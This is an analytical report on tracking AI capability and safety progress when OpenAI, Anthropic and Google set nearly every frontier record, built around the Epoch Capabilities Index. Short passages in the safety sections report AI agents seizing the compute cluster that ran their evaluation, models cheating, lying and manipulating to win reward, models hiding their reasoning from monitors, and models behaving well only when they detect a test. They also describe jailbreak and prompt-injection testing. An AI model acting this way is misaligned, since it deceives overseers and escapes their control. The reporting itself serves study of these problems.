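# Measuring AI safety progress when a few firms dominate aggregate capability indicators

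## Capability, safety and the few firms at the frontier

Companies, governments and researchers follow progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mainly through tests of what AI models can do. Several groups combine results from such tests into a single figure, which usually tracks the best model available at the time. Two or three companies have built almost every record-setting model, so a jump in the figure often means only that one of them has released a strong model. Anyone judging whether safety is keeping up then has to ask what the jump shows about safety, and at which companies.

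A result from December 2026 illustrates the difficulty. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, often before their release, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy as its hardest cyberattack test. The network took five months to design, build and secure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two models from the American company OpenAI solved the test the first time the Institute used it, and one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, needed just over five hours and no human help. The Institute planned to test other companies' models later. The network had no human defenders, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally stop an AI system from assisting an attack. The result is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI's models can do, but no evidence about the protections on its public products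 or about any other developer.

### Benchmarks, indices and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a collection of mathematics problems, that researchers use to compare models. Once the best models score near 100 per cent, a benchmark no longer shows which of them is more capable. A capability index addresses this problem by combining results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. A prominent example, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) from the research organisation Epoch AI, places models and benchmarks on one scale using a statistical model from educational testing. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it aims to measure a broad ability that is useful across many tasks. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

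The frontier is the highest capability score any model has reached by a given date, and a frontier developer is a company whose models are judged to be at or close to it. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the top. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI but trailed it by three points on the index of Artificial Analysis, another testing firm. The frontier in this sense covers only models that outsiders can score. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relays a report by the news site Axios that some unreleased models are far more capable than the public ones.

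An open-weight model is one whose parameters, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with over 100 contributing experts, points out that a developer cannot recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where nobody monitors them. What the developer learns or promises after release therefore has little effect on copies people have already downloaded.

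A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger protections. In OpenAI's policy, as Bengio and colleagues summarise the 2025 version, a model reaches "High" when it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards and security controls in place. A model reaches "Critical" when it could open unprecedented new routes to harm, and OpenAI must then halt further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. Meta's policy of the same year also had a "High" level, but Meta would not release a model that reached it. Each company writes its own thresholds, and no conversion exists between them and an index score, so a ten-point rise on the ECI may or may not take a model across one.

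### How one firm moves a best-so-far measure

A best-so-far measure is a running maximum, the highest score at each date among all models released by then. Suppose ten developers each have a best model at 150 points, and one of them releases a model at 160. The frontier rises by ten points, but the average of the developers' best scores rises by only one, and the typical developer's best score stays at 150. This is a concentrated gain, a rise in the aggregate that comes from one or a few developers while the others' scores stay the same.

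The same arithmetic can hide broad progress among developers. If one developer is at 150 and nine are at 130, and all nine reach 149 within a year, the average of the ten rises by about 17 points but the frontier does not rise. A running maximum also cannot fall, even if the leader withdraws its best model.

The maximum is still worth watching because the most capable model marks the limit of what anyone could do with AI, and it can affect people who never use it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded review of nine companies by a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser. It also wrote working exploits for them, with some runs costing under $50. Only one company made this advance, but nearly everyone uses the vulnerable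 software. A gain at one company can therefore increase danger to the public, even though it reveals almost nothing about how fast the other developers are moving or how well any of them is protecting the public.

### Four things that people call safety progress

Safety claims are harder to compare than capability claims, partly because "safety progress" can mean a change in any of four things.

One part of AI safety is model behaviour, meaning what a model does when nobody is trying to misuse it, including whether it stays within its assigned task. The Hugging Face hack of 2026 is an example of bad behaviour. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing ended up taking over the cluster of computers that ran their evaluation. Progress would mean such conduct becoming rarer, including when models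 are more capable and the rewards for cheating are greater.

Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with serious harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and filtering its inputs and outputs. Testers measure safeguards by attacking them, sometimes to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way of getting round a model's safety rules. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of testing, says the Institute's attackers needed minutes to find one for one generation of models and several hours for a later generation. The technology news site DIGIT puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold.

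Company conduct covers the tests a developer runs, the policies it adopts and how it governs itself. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated documents in 2025 that describe how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable.

Research knowledge is what scientists know how to do, whether or not any company does it. It includes interpretability, the attempt to read a model's internal computations. Bengio and colleagues describe a proof of concept in which interpretability tools could help evaluators identify harmful behaviours in a language model. They add that such methods are uncommon and that nobody has shown them to be competitive with other evaluation methods.

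Model behaviour, safeguards, company conduct and research knowledge can change independently, so one can improve while another gets worse. A company can publish a careful policy while its newest model behaves worse than the last, and a good filter can block harm that the model behind it would otherwise do. Behaviour is a property of a particular model, safeguards protect against misuse of the product that carries them, and conduct is up to each company. Only research knowledge becomes available to the whole field once published, and other developers still have to adopt it.

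### Who sees safety falling behind, and who sees progress

The evidence of progress is best for safeguards. Besides the jailbreak result, Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in what a model reads, became steadily less successful against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate within ten attempts was still relatively high, however, and the figures came from the developers. They also cite a crowd-sourced project that collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In Britain's tests, too, every system could be bypassed in some way, and Computer Weekly reports that protection varied wildly between companies. Because of that variation, a comparison between two generations of models, such as the 40-fold figure, can reflect the work of one careful developer. Gains in safeguards can therefore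 be concentrated, as gains in capability are.

The Institute measured rising ability over much the same period. Computer Weekly reports that models completed about half of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks, up from under 10 per cent. The 40-fold gain in safeguards and the fivefold gain in ability do not show that safety is improving faster than ability, because the first is measured in hours of an expert's effort and the second in the share of tasks completed.

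British ministers have been relatively hopeful. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described work with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before systems are widely used. His claim is about how companies act with a government tester involved, and he made it while the government was presenting its own institute's work.

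Opinion on company conduct is otherwise mostly negative. Bengio and colleagues consider the spread of safety policies notable, but observe that no standardised external audits exist and that the policies typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation or nuclear power. The Future of Life Institute, with evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a panel of seven experts, went further, finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines. Several companies had also published fuller safety policies, but the Institute said these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The panel's grades are expert judgements with discretionary weights, but the retreat from the pledges is documented independently of the grades.

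The Future of Life Institute also explains why such pledges are fragile when a few firms compete. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, on condition that well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time under verifiable terms. Neither offered to move first. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86*, a newsletter of November 2026, reports a related public statement about Anthropic alone, in which more than 1,000 signatories accuse the company of having "watered down its safety commitments". The Center led the statement, and signatures show only how many people share a view, so this adds less than the Future of Life Institute's comparison of policies.

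The most recent official warning, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), mainly concerns research knowledge. The Institute's two directors published it on 30 November. They write that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. They are "highly uncertain" but believe that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports the further caveats that much of the data behind the letter consists of the developers' internal measurements and that shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress.

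This letter is compatible with the Institute's earlier good news about jailbreaks. The Trends Report describes how long existing safeguards held against human attackers. The letter is about whether any known technique will hold for systems that do not exist yet, and a lack of evidence on that point is not evidence that the techniques will fail.

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to Wiblin's summary of his November 2026 lectures, he argues that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. He adds that penalising the cheating sometimes teaches a model to cheat more cleverly, and that none of the available fixes is reliable yet. Business Standard's account of the Axios report describes similar behaviour, with some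 internal models concealing their reasoning or giving explanations that merely satisfy human monitors. But that account relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders cannot examine the models.

### Why safety has no headline figure

Capability indices work because models that do well on one test of ability tend to do well on others, so a single number loses fairly little information. There is no similar reason to expect one quantity to underlie the four kinds of safety progress. Their natural measures are an incident rate, hours of attacker effort, a reviewer's grade and a judgement about the state of a science.

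Safety data are also thinner than capability data. Epoch AI infers how hard each benchmark is from the results of models that took several of the same tests, and it scores a model only if it has at least four benchmark results. Safety results seldom overlap that much. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which found that reporting on responsible-AI benchmarks remains sparse compared with reporting on capability, and which counted 362 documented AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The incident count grows with the number of users and the number of people recording incidents, as well as with the danger of the systems, so it is hard to use as a headline figure for safety.

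Safety tests are harder to interpret than capability tests, even when every developer runs them. Some largely reward general ability, so a developer can present a capability gain as a safety gain, a practice known as safetywashing. Many depend on the skill and patience of an attacker, and attackers' methods change over time. In others, the right answer depends on who is asking. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a request to explain weaknesses in national biothreat response strategies, which could come from a student or from somebody planning an attack. They also report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when observed can therefore get a good safety score, whereas recognising a mathematics test does not by itself help a model that lacks the ability to pass it.

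Even if every model were scored with perfect accuracy, evaluators would still have to choose how to combine the scores. The maximum is a natural summary of capability, because one model is enough to make something possible. But an attacker who can choose among several sufficiently capable models will look for the least protected one, so the safeguards on the best-defended model are a poor measure of how exposed the public is.

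## How a capability index is built and which firms move it

Identifying the most capable model requires scores for all models on one scale. No single benchmark provides that for long, because leading models soon get near-perfect scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a benchmark also fails at the bottom of its range, where two models can both score 0 per cent even if one is far worse than the other. Models now improve so fast that they spend little time in the middle of the range, where a benchmark can tell them apart.

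The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, so models tested only on old benchmarks can be placed on the same scale as models tested only on new ones. Epoch AI's index, the ECI, uses this method. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper, and members of its safety team worked on it. Epoch AI holds full rights to the index and publishes the code.

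### The tests that go in

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. It runs some of the tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards and from developers' own reports. To extend the scale back in time, it added older benchmarks with scores that developers had published. Every result must be a number between 0 and 1, which rules out leaderboards such as WebDev Arena that rank models by head-to-head contests.

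An early edition of Epoch AI's index drew on 1,123 results for 147 models and 39 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 5,733 results, so about four-fifths were missing. By July 2026 the index covered 168 models and, by Epoch AI's count, more than 50 benchmarks.

### From test results to a score

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that relates models to benchmarks:

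expected score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the capability of model m, reported as its ECI. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

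ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21 and WeirdML a slope of 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty, so its expected score is σ(0.21 × 4.6), or about 72 per cent, on ARC-AGI and σ(0.08 × 4.6), or about 59 per cent, on WeirdML. Moving from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. A steep benchmark thus distinguishes well between models near its difficulty but hardly at all between others, while a shallow one distinguishes weakly over a wide range.

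Real results scatter around the curve. The statistical model allows each benchmark a different amount of scatter, which is largest where the expected score is 50 per cent and shrinks towards 0 and 100. The fitting is Bayesian, so it starts with a wide range of possible capabilities and difficulties and uses the observed results to produce a probability distribution over them. It uses only benchmark results, not release date, developer or computing power, so a company's reputation cannot raise its score.

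### How shared tests connect models years apart

The early edition from Epoch AI includes results on three mathematics benchmarks of very different difficulty: GSM8K (school word problems), OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) and FrontierMath (problems of up to research level). Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, scored 17 per cent on GSM8K and has no result on the other two. GPT-5, at its medium reasoning setting, scored 87 per cent on Mock AIME and 25 per cent on FrontierMath but has no result on GSM8K. The two models therefore cannot be compared directly on these tests.

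Models that took both GSM8K and Mock AIME allow the fit to place the two tests on one difficulty scale. GPT-4 scored 92 per cent on GSM8K and 1 per cent on Mock AIME, so the fit rates Mock AIME as much harder. GPT-5's strong result on Mock AIME then puts it far above GPT-4, which is far above Llama 2-7B.

Some links between benchmarks are weaker than others. Only five models in that dataset have results on both tests, and all five scored between 82 and 92 per cent on GSM8K and between 1 and 7 per cent on Mock AIME. Scores that close to 0 or 100 per cent give only a rough estimate of the difference in difficulty between the two tests. The other benchmarks in the index make the estimate more precise, but comparisons across several years still depend on chains of such links.

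### Fixing the scale and the intervals

The formula does not fix the units of the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Epoch AI sets the units after fitting, by shifting and stretching the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.6 units a year on the unscaled version, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The difference between those two models is 12.4 points on the ECI scale of September 2026.

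A model's published score is the mean of its probability distribution, and its 90 per cent credible interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are defined as 130 and 150. Every other model's interval shows the uncertainty in its position relative to those two.

The current rule requires each model to have at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 after normalisation, which can exclude strong models as well as weak ones. A new model that scored above 90 per cent on nearly every test would have to wait for harder tests before it could be included.

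### The frontier line and how fast it rises

Epoch AI draws the frontier as the running maximum of these scores by release date. There is no minimum margin, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as a new record.

Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The best models without this training improved by 6 points a year. Both kinds of model were setting records of their own in late 2024 and early 2025, so this compares two types of model as well as two periods.

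An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data to December 2025 and found that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. That implies about 8 points a year for the earlier period. Counting only the increases in the record gives a much lower figure for that period, because GPT-4 held the top place for most of the year before April 2024 and the record rose by only 1.4 points in the 13 months after its release. The size of the acceleration therefore depends on how analysts fit a line through a few early models, but every method shows faster growth later.

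Epoch AI also found an acceleration in other measures of capability. It cautions that the gains may be less general than they appear from the headline numbers, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) works best on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Many benchmarks test these same subjects.

In September 2026 Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, the highest it had recorded by then.

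### Which companies set the records

The table lists every overall record in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition, which ends before GPT-6 Astra. Each step is the difference from the previous record.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.19 | – |
| Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.51 | 0.32 |
| Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.61 | 1.10 |
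| May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.80 | 1.19 |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.00 | 1.20 |
| Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.64 | 6.64 |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.67 | 6.03 |
| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.29 | 0.29 |
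| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.55 | 2.33 |
| Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.48 | 0.77 |

Epoch AI refits the whole index when new models and benchmarks arrive, so old scores shift even if nobody has retested the models. In the July edition, the frontier rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The totals below show how many ECI points each developer added to the frontier in each edition.

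| Steps set by | July edition, to GPT-5.5 Pro | September edition, to GPT-5.5 Pro | September edition, to Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 27.2 | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Google | 5.1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 35.5 | 35.5 | 36.3 |

OpenAI's share of the rise to GPT-5.5 Pro is 77 per cent in the July edition and 82 per cent in the September one. Anthropic's share halved, and about half of that loss comes from one model, Claude Opus 4.6. In July it scored 155.55, ahead of the earlier leader, GPT-5.2 Pro, at 154.72. In September it scored 154.98 against GPT-5.2 Pro's 155.07, so it no longer counted as a record.

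Much of the rise also came from one breakthrough. OpenAI's first two reasoning models to set records, o1-mini and o1, added 12.7 points in just over three months, more than a third of the whole rise to GPT-5.5 Pro. Excluding those two gains, OpenAI still accounts for about 73 per cent of the rise, so its lead does not depend on them.

Product decisions also affect each firm's share. Five of OpenAI's records belong to "Pro" versions, which the company released alongside or after a standard model. If only the standard versions counted, OpenAI's share of the rise to Claude Fable 5 would fall from 81 to 71 per cent, and Anthropic's contribution would grow from 2.3 to 5.3 points.

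The tally is a poor measure of how much each company improved. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026, Anthropic's best score rose from 130.0 to 157.7 without setting a record on the September list. That gain of nearly 28 points adds nothing to Anthropic's tally because another company's model was always slightly ahead. A leave-one-out frontier, recomputed without one developer's models, would show such progress. The tally does show that three companies, all American, set every record, and that OpenAI set most of them.

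### Time at the top

GPT-4 held the lead for 352 days, far longer than any model since. Epoch AI counted 17 leading models from February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. Their median time in the lead was about seven weeks. The longest times were 98 days for o1, 96 for o1-mini and 84 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* presents this as a sign of much fiercer competition, and also of how far ahead GPT-4 was at its launch. The competition is real, but the 17 changes of leading model were not all changes of company. On the September list, which also has 17 leaders after GPT-4, the lead passed from one company to another nine times. In the other eight cases, one OpenAI model replaced another. A company that releases new versions more often shortens the median stay at the top even if no rival comes any closer.

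Counting days gives a similar result. From the release of Claude 3 Opus to that of Claude Fable 5, OpenAI held the top place about 80 per cent of the time, Anthropic 15 per cent and Google 5 per cent. Anthropic or Google took the lead four times in that period, and OpenAI took it back within 16 to 84 days.

Some changes at the top are too small to trust. In June 2026, ProPakistani, a Pakistani news site, reported that Claude Fable 5 had reached 161 and overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro, at 160. GPT-5.5 Pro led the July edition by 161.29 to 161.00, and Claude Fable 5 led again in September, by 162.48 to 161.71. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap almost entirely. Epoch AI acknowledges that it counts any increase as a change at the top, and says that several stays at the top would lengthen moderately if it counted only statistically significant increases.

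### How far the method shapes the result

The credible intervals depend on modelling choices as well as evidence. The interval for GPT-5.5 Pro was 158.4 to 170.3 in July and 159.0 to 164.9 in September, about half as wide. Other recent models' intervals also narrowed. GPT-5 had an interval in July but none in September, which suggests that much of the narrowing came from how the fit treats the anchor models. The intervals also don't account for the possibility that the S-shaped curve is the wrong model.

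*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, raises a more basic objection about the spacing of the scale. It compares the index to IQ and argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on both scales, so a rise in IQ from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as one from 85 to 100. It also argues that the quantity underlying the ECI is a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which can be a distorted reflection of capability.

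Epoch AI partly answers this concern. It treats the scale as linear, so in theory a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on it, but it accepts that other things people care about may not rise in proportion. It also reports that when the index launched, a five-point gain corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by the organisation METR. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that AI models can complete. This comparison makes the scale more meaningful, but it was approximate and may not last.

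The objection affects some of the figures for the three companies more than others. Rescaling the index without changing the order of the models would not change which companies set records or how many days each spent at the top. It would change each company's share of the rise in points, because those shares assume that a point gained near 127 is worth as much as one gained near 160. The claim that OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records after GPT-4 is therefore more robust than the claim that it supplied four-fifths of the progress.

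Another problem is that the choice of benchmarks depends on what the leading models can already do. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that are not yet saturated, so the tests change in response to the models they are meant to measure. The essay therefore calls benchmarks "substantially endogenous to the models." The tests that replace a saturated one reflect what researchers find interesting at the time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), seven of the benchmarks added around July 2026 feed into the index.

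Developers can influence the results more directly, by publishing only flattering scores or by training their models to do well on particular tests. To counter selective publication, Epoch AI includes its own evaluations and those of independent leaderboards, which are published whatever the outcome. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it for models with few independent results. Epoch AI has no comparable remedy for training to the test, and acknowledges that it may overestimate some models as a result. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train to the test more aggressively, in which case the true gap between open and proprietary models is wider than the index shows.

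Test conditions also affect the score. In one case, Epoch AI's own 16 runs averaged 0.55, with an error of 0.03, and differed from results published elsewhere. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, which evaluators often do not report. Changing a model's settings can move its score more than a new leader moves the record. In the early edition, which scored each setting separately, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 without extended reasoning and 142.5 with it. This 4.4-point difference is larger than any step on the record list except those of o1-mini and o1.

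Epoch AI concentrates on models that might be at the frontier, so it covers weaker and less prominent ones less thoroughly. In the July table, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had no score, although both had been released. These gaps would affect an average over all developers more than they affect the frontier. Scores for older models have wide intervals, and GPT-4's in the September edition runs from 120.8 to 130.1. That range of over nine points is more than the tally credits to Google and Anthropic combined, and GPT-4 is the starting point for the attribution.

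A single score may combine several abilities, so a model that excels at mathematics can score the same as one that excels at long programming tasks. Ho and colleagues call the assumption of one capability per model "over-simplified" but defend it as practical, since the resulting ranking is plausible and the method needs no new tests. One Bayesian variant of the index estimates four abilities for each model instead of one. It does so because some tests are trivial for people and hard for AI models, which a single order of difficulty cannot represent once human results are included.

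Epoch AI takes the simpler approach of publishing separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It notes that a specialised model may receive a low general score despite being very capable in its own field. In a discussion of the launch post, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member also mentioned plans to let users choose their own benchmarks. The code is public, so outsiders can already try other choices, which they cannot do with any private index that a developer keeps for its unreleased models.

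The choice of tests can decide which company appears to lead, as it did in November 2026, when the ECI and the Artificial Analysis (2026) index ranked GPT-6.2 Astra differently.

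## Separating one firm's gains from progress across the field

A developer appears in a list of records only when it beats everyone else, so the list shows little about the other developers' progress. An average over developers can measure that progress, but the result depends heavily on the choice of average. In an invented example, four developers' best models score 160, 150, 145 and 140, and the developers' shares of all AI use are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The leader then releases a model that scores 170, and the other three release nothing.

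| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 160 | 170 | 10 |
| Usage-weighted mean | 154.5 | 160.5 | 6 |
| Plain mean | 148.75 | 151.25 | 2.5 |
| Median | 147.5 | 147.5 | 0 |

The usage-weighted mean weights each score by the developer's share of use, so it describes the model behind an average request. The plain mean counts every developer equally. The median is the midpoint of the ranked scores and describes the typical developer. It does not change when one firm's gains leave the middle of the ranking the same.

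If the leader stays at 160 and the other three developers gain ten points each, the maximum does not rise, while the usage-weighted mean rises by 4, the plain mean by 7.5 and the median by 10. Comparing the maximum with the median therefore separates a concentrated gain from broad progress. One mean alone cannot do this, because the usage-weighted mean rises by 6 whether the leader alone gains ten points or all four developers gain six.

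Both means also depend on the spacing of the ECI scale, which is disputed, but identifying the leading and median developers requires only the order of the scores.

### Seven developers over one year

The table below applies this to real scores from Epoch AI's July 2026 model tables. It compares the best models of seven large developers on 9 June 2025 and 9 June 2026. All the scores come from one edition of the index, so refitting cannot distort the comparison.

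| Developer | Best ECI, June 2025 | Best ECI, June 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 147.1 | 161.3 | 14.2 |
| Google | 146.2 | 155.1 | 8.9 |
| Anthropic | 143.1 | 161.0 | 17.9 |
| DeepSeek | 142.0 | 149.7 | 7.7 |
| xAI | 141.1 | 148.9 | 7.9 |
| Alibaba | 139.6 | 153.2 | 13.6 |
| Meta | 133.0 | 154.6 | 21.5 |

Over the year the maximum rose by 14.2 points, the mean by about 13.1 and the median by 12.6. On these figures progress was broad, since the typical developer gained almost as much as the frontier did. Meta contributed a lot by replacing its weak Llama 4 models with Muse Spark, but the mean gain without Meta is still 11.7 points. Google, DeepSeek and xAI gained less than nine points each and fell further behind.

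The choice of developers makes the field's progress look somewhat better than it is. All seven are large companies that were still competing at the second date. A list that included smaller companies, or ones that had dropped out, might show slower progress in the middle of the ranking.

The length of the window also affects how concentrated progress looks. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April 2026, the maximum rose by 3.4 points and the median did not change. A single release nearly always looks like a concentrated gain, even in a year when most developers are improving quickly.

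### Gaps in points and in months

The simplest measure of one firm's lead is the gap between it and the second, third or median developer. In the invented example, the leader's gap grows from 10 to 20 points over the second developer, from 15 to 25 over the third, and from 12.5 to 22.5 over the median.

The size of a leading firm's gap can depend heavily on which rival it is compared with. On 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, OpenAI led Anthropic by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. OpenAI led Google, in third place, by 6.2 points and the median of the seven developers by 6.7. The gap to second place alone suggests that no firm leads, when in fact OpenAI and Anthropic are both well ahead of the rest.

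Analysts often convert gaps in points into months, because points mean little to most readers. One method is to divide the gap by the frontier's rate of progress. Epoch AI measured that rate at 14 points a year from September 2024, so Google's 6.2-point gap equals about five months. The other method is to find when the frontier passed the follower's present score. The frontier passed Google's 155.1 on 5 February 2026, which gives a lag of about four months. The results differ because the frontier moves in jumps, while the first method assumes steady progress.

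A lag measured on a single day can also mislead. Between releases, a follower falls one day further behind each day, then catches up all at once when it releases a new model. The measured lag can therefore be several months longer just before a release than just after it. Averaging over many days, as Epoch AI does for groups of developers, removes most of this effect.

### The frontier without one developer

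A leave-one-out frontier is the best score that remains when one developer's models are removed from the table. In the invented example, the frontier without the leader is 150 both before and after the leader's release, so the leader's contribution on this measure grows from 10 points to 20.

Removing a developer lowers the frontier only on days when that developer holds the record. OpenAI set 12 of the 17 records after GPT-4, but Google took the record on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro, so removing OpenAI's models would not have lowered that day's frontier. The table shows the frontier on five dates in the July edition and, where removal changes it, the best remaining model.

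| Date | Full frontier | Without OpenAI | Without Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 (GPT-5) | 147.1 (Grok 4) | 150.0 |
| 18 Nov 2025 | 153.4 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 153.4 | 150.5 (GPT-5 Pro) |
| 5 Feb 2026 | 155.9 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 155.6 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 155.9 |
| 23 Apr 2026 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 156.3 (Claude Opus 4.7) | 161.3 |
| 9 Jun 2026 | 161.3 (GPT-5.5 Pro) | 161.0 (Claude Fable 5) | 161.3 |

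Removing OpenAI lowers the frontier by 2.4 points, averaged over every day from the release of GPT-5 to that of Claude Fable 5. That is about two months of progress at the recent rate. Removing Google lowers it by 0.2 points on average. Removing Anthropic makes no difference in this edition, although Anthropic ranked second among developers for much of the spring.

Removing OpenAI from the frontier gives a very different impression from the record list, which credits OpenAI with about four-fifths of the rise since GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet held the record at 130.0 on 20 June 2024. From then until 9 June 2026, the full frontier rose by 31.3 points and the frontier without OpenAI rose by 31.0. OpenAI usually reached each level first, but other firms reached nearly the same level soon afterwards. The result depends on the end date, since by 23 April 2026 the frontier without OpenAI had risen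 by only 26.3 points, because Anthropic had not yet released a model comparable to GPT-5.5 Pro.

When two firms are nearly tied for the lead, removing only one makes the field look less concentrated than it is. In June 2026, removing either OpenAI or Anthropic would have lowered the frontier by 0.3 points at most. Removing both would have lowered it by 6.2 points, to the score of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Analysts who suspect a duopoly should test removing two developers together as well as one at a time.

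The leave-one-out frontier also does not show what would have happened if a company had never existed. OpenAI released o1, a record-setting reasoning model, in December 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, a month later. Deleting o1 from a table leaves R1 in place, even though DeepSeek may have learned from OpenAI's example. It also doesn't account for the money rivals might not have spent without OpenAI to compete against, or for similar models OpenAI's staff might have built elsewhere. The measure does show who else had a comparable model on a given day, which is often what regulators and customers want to know.

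### Concentration and the influence of large firms

Economists usually describe how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared market shares:

H = Σ s_i²

Here s_i is the share of firm i. The index is 1 for a monopoly and 1/N for N firms of equal size, so 1/H is the number of equal firms that would give the same concentration. In the invented example, H = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42, the same concentration as a market of about 2.4 equal firms. H stays at 0.42 after the leader's gain because only the scores changed, not the shares.

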